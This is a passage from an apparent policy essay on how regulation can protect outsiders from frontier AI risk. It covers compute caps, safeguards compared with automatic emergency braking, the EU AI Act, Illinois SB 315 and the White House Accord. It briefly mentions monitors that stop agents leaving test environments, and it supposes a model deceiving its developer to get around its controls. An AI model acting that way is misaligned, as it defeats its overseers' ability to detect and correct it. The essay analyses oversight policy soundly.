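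A cap on capability could do the same for alignment research. In the model based on Trammell's work, doubling the safety work made outsiders safer only when a cap kept the lab from raising capability in response. But capability is much harder to measure than speed. A government could instead limit the computing power that labs use for training, which it can measure, but it would have to keep lowering the limit as better algorithms let labs build more capable systems with the same computing power.

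A cap in one country could also push dangerous projects into others, much as banks that faced strict rules at home tended to lend more loosely abroad. And a government that fears losing a race may exempt its own projects.

Regulators can also require safeguards that protect outsiders directly, such as brakes that engage automatically when a car detects a pedestrian. In *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (2022), Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars with this feature had about 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes and about 30 percent fewer pedestrian crashes that caused injuries. Because these were real crashes, the results should reflect any tendency to pay less attention in a car that brakes by itself, although careful drivers may have been more likely to buy one.

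Cicchino found no evidence that the brakes helped on dark roads without streetlights, on roads with speed limits of at least 50 miles per hour, or when the car was turning. This is a serious weakness, since most American pedestrian deaths happen after dark. It is also a reason to combine the brakes with lower speed limits.

The closest equivalents in AI are monitors that stop an agent when it leaves a test environment, and training that makes a model refuse to attack systems it has no permission to enter. Customers may not pay extra for these safeguards, because they mostly benefit people who never use the product. Labs could still respond to the safeguards by running more dangerous systems, so the safeguards would protect outsiders most reliably when combined with a cap.

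### The laws in force and the White House Accord

Bengio and colleagues report that most efforts to manage AI risk are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law. The table compares two of these laws with the voluntary agreement that American labs signed in September 2026.

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for providers of general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU budget |
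| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State fund |
| White House Accord | None | Nobody |

In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose AI. A lab with $50 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion, enough to influence its decisions. The AI Act applies to foreign labs that offer their models in the EU. But it defines the "systemic risk" that triggers its strictest duties by impact on the EU market, so the Commission has little reason to act on harm that falls entirely on people outside the EU.

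The EU has also revised its rules on defective products to cover software, including AI, sold after December 9, 2026. People can claim compensation without proving negligence if a defective system injures them or destroys their property or data. But they still have to show that the product was defective, and companies such as Hugging Face can't use the rules to claim for their own losses.

Illinois adopted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. At the signing, Governor JB Pritzker warned against letting a few companies "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people," according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must pay for a yearly independent audit from 2028. California and New York have no such requirement,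 according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The penalties are tiny for companies of this size. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, about as much as OpenAI said it was spending every two days to search its records. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, only the state's attorney general can sue over a violation, and victims get none of the penalty money. Victims can still sue under other laws, and ordinary liability law remains their main route to compensation.

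The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the bill, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. It doesn't limit where the victims live, so labs have to consider people in other countries when they assess these risks. But it excludes lawful activities of the federal government, which could leave out a military AI project.

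The same text gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Most of the break-ins of 2026 probably wouldn't have qualified, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The exception might be a case where a model deceived its developer to get around its controls and so showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

The White House Accord covers this kind of incident more directly. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models for unintended hacking, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an external auditor, and have a board committee review the results. But Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord isn't legally binding and has no penalties or supervising agency. None of its four controls would compensate victims, at home or abroad.

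On December 3, the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the same time, 120 days after Trump announced it in October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

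Congress could override parts of the Illinois law before the first audits. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. According to a summary that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published in November, states could keep laws that give more protection. Lawmakers and industry representatives were still arguing in early December over how much power states should have, as Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports.
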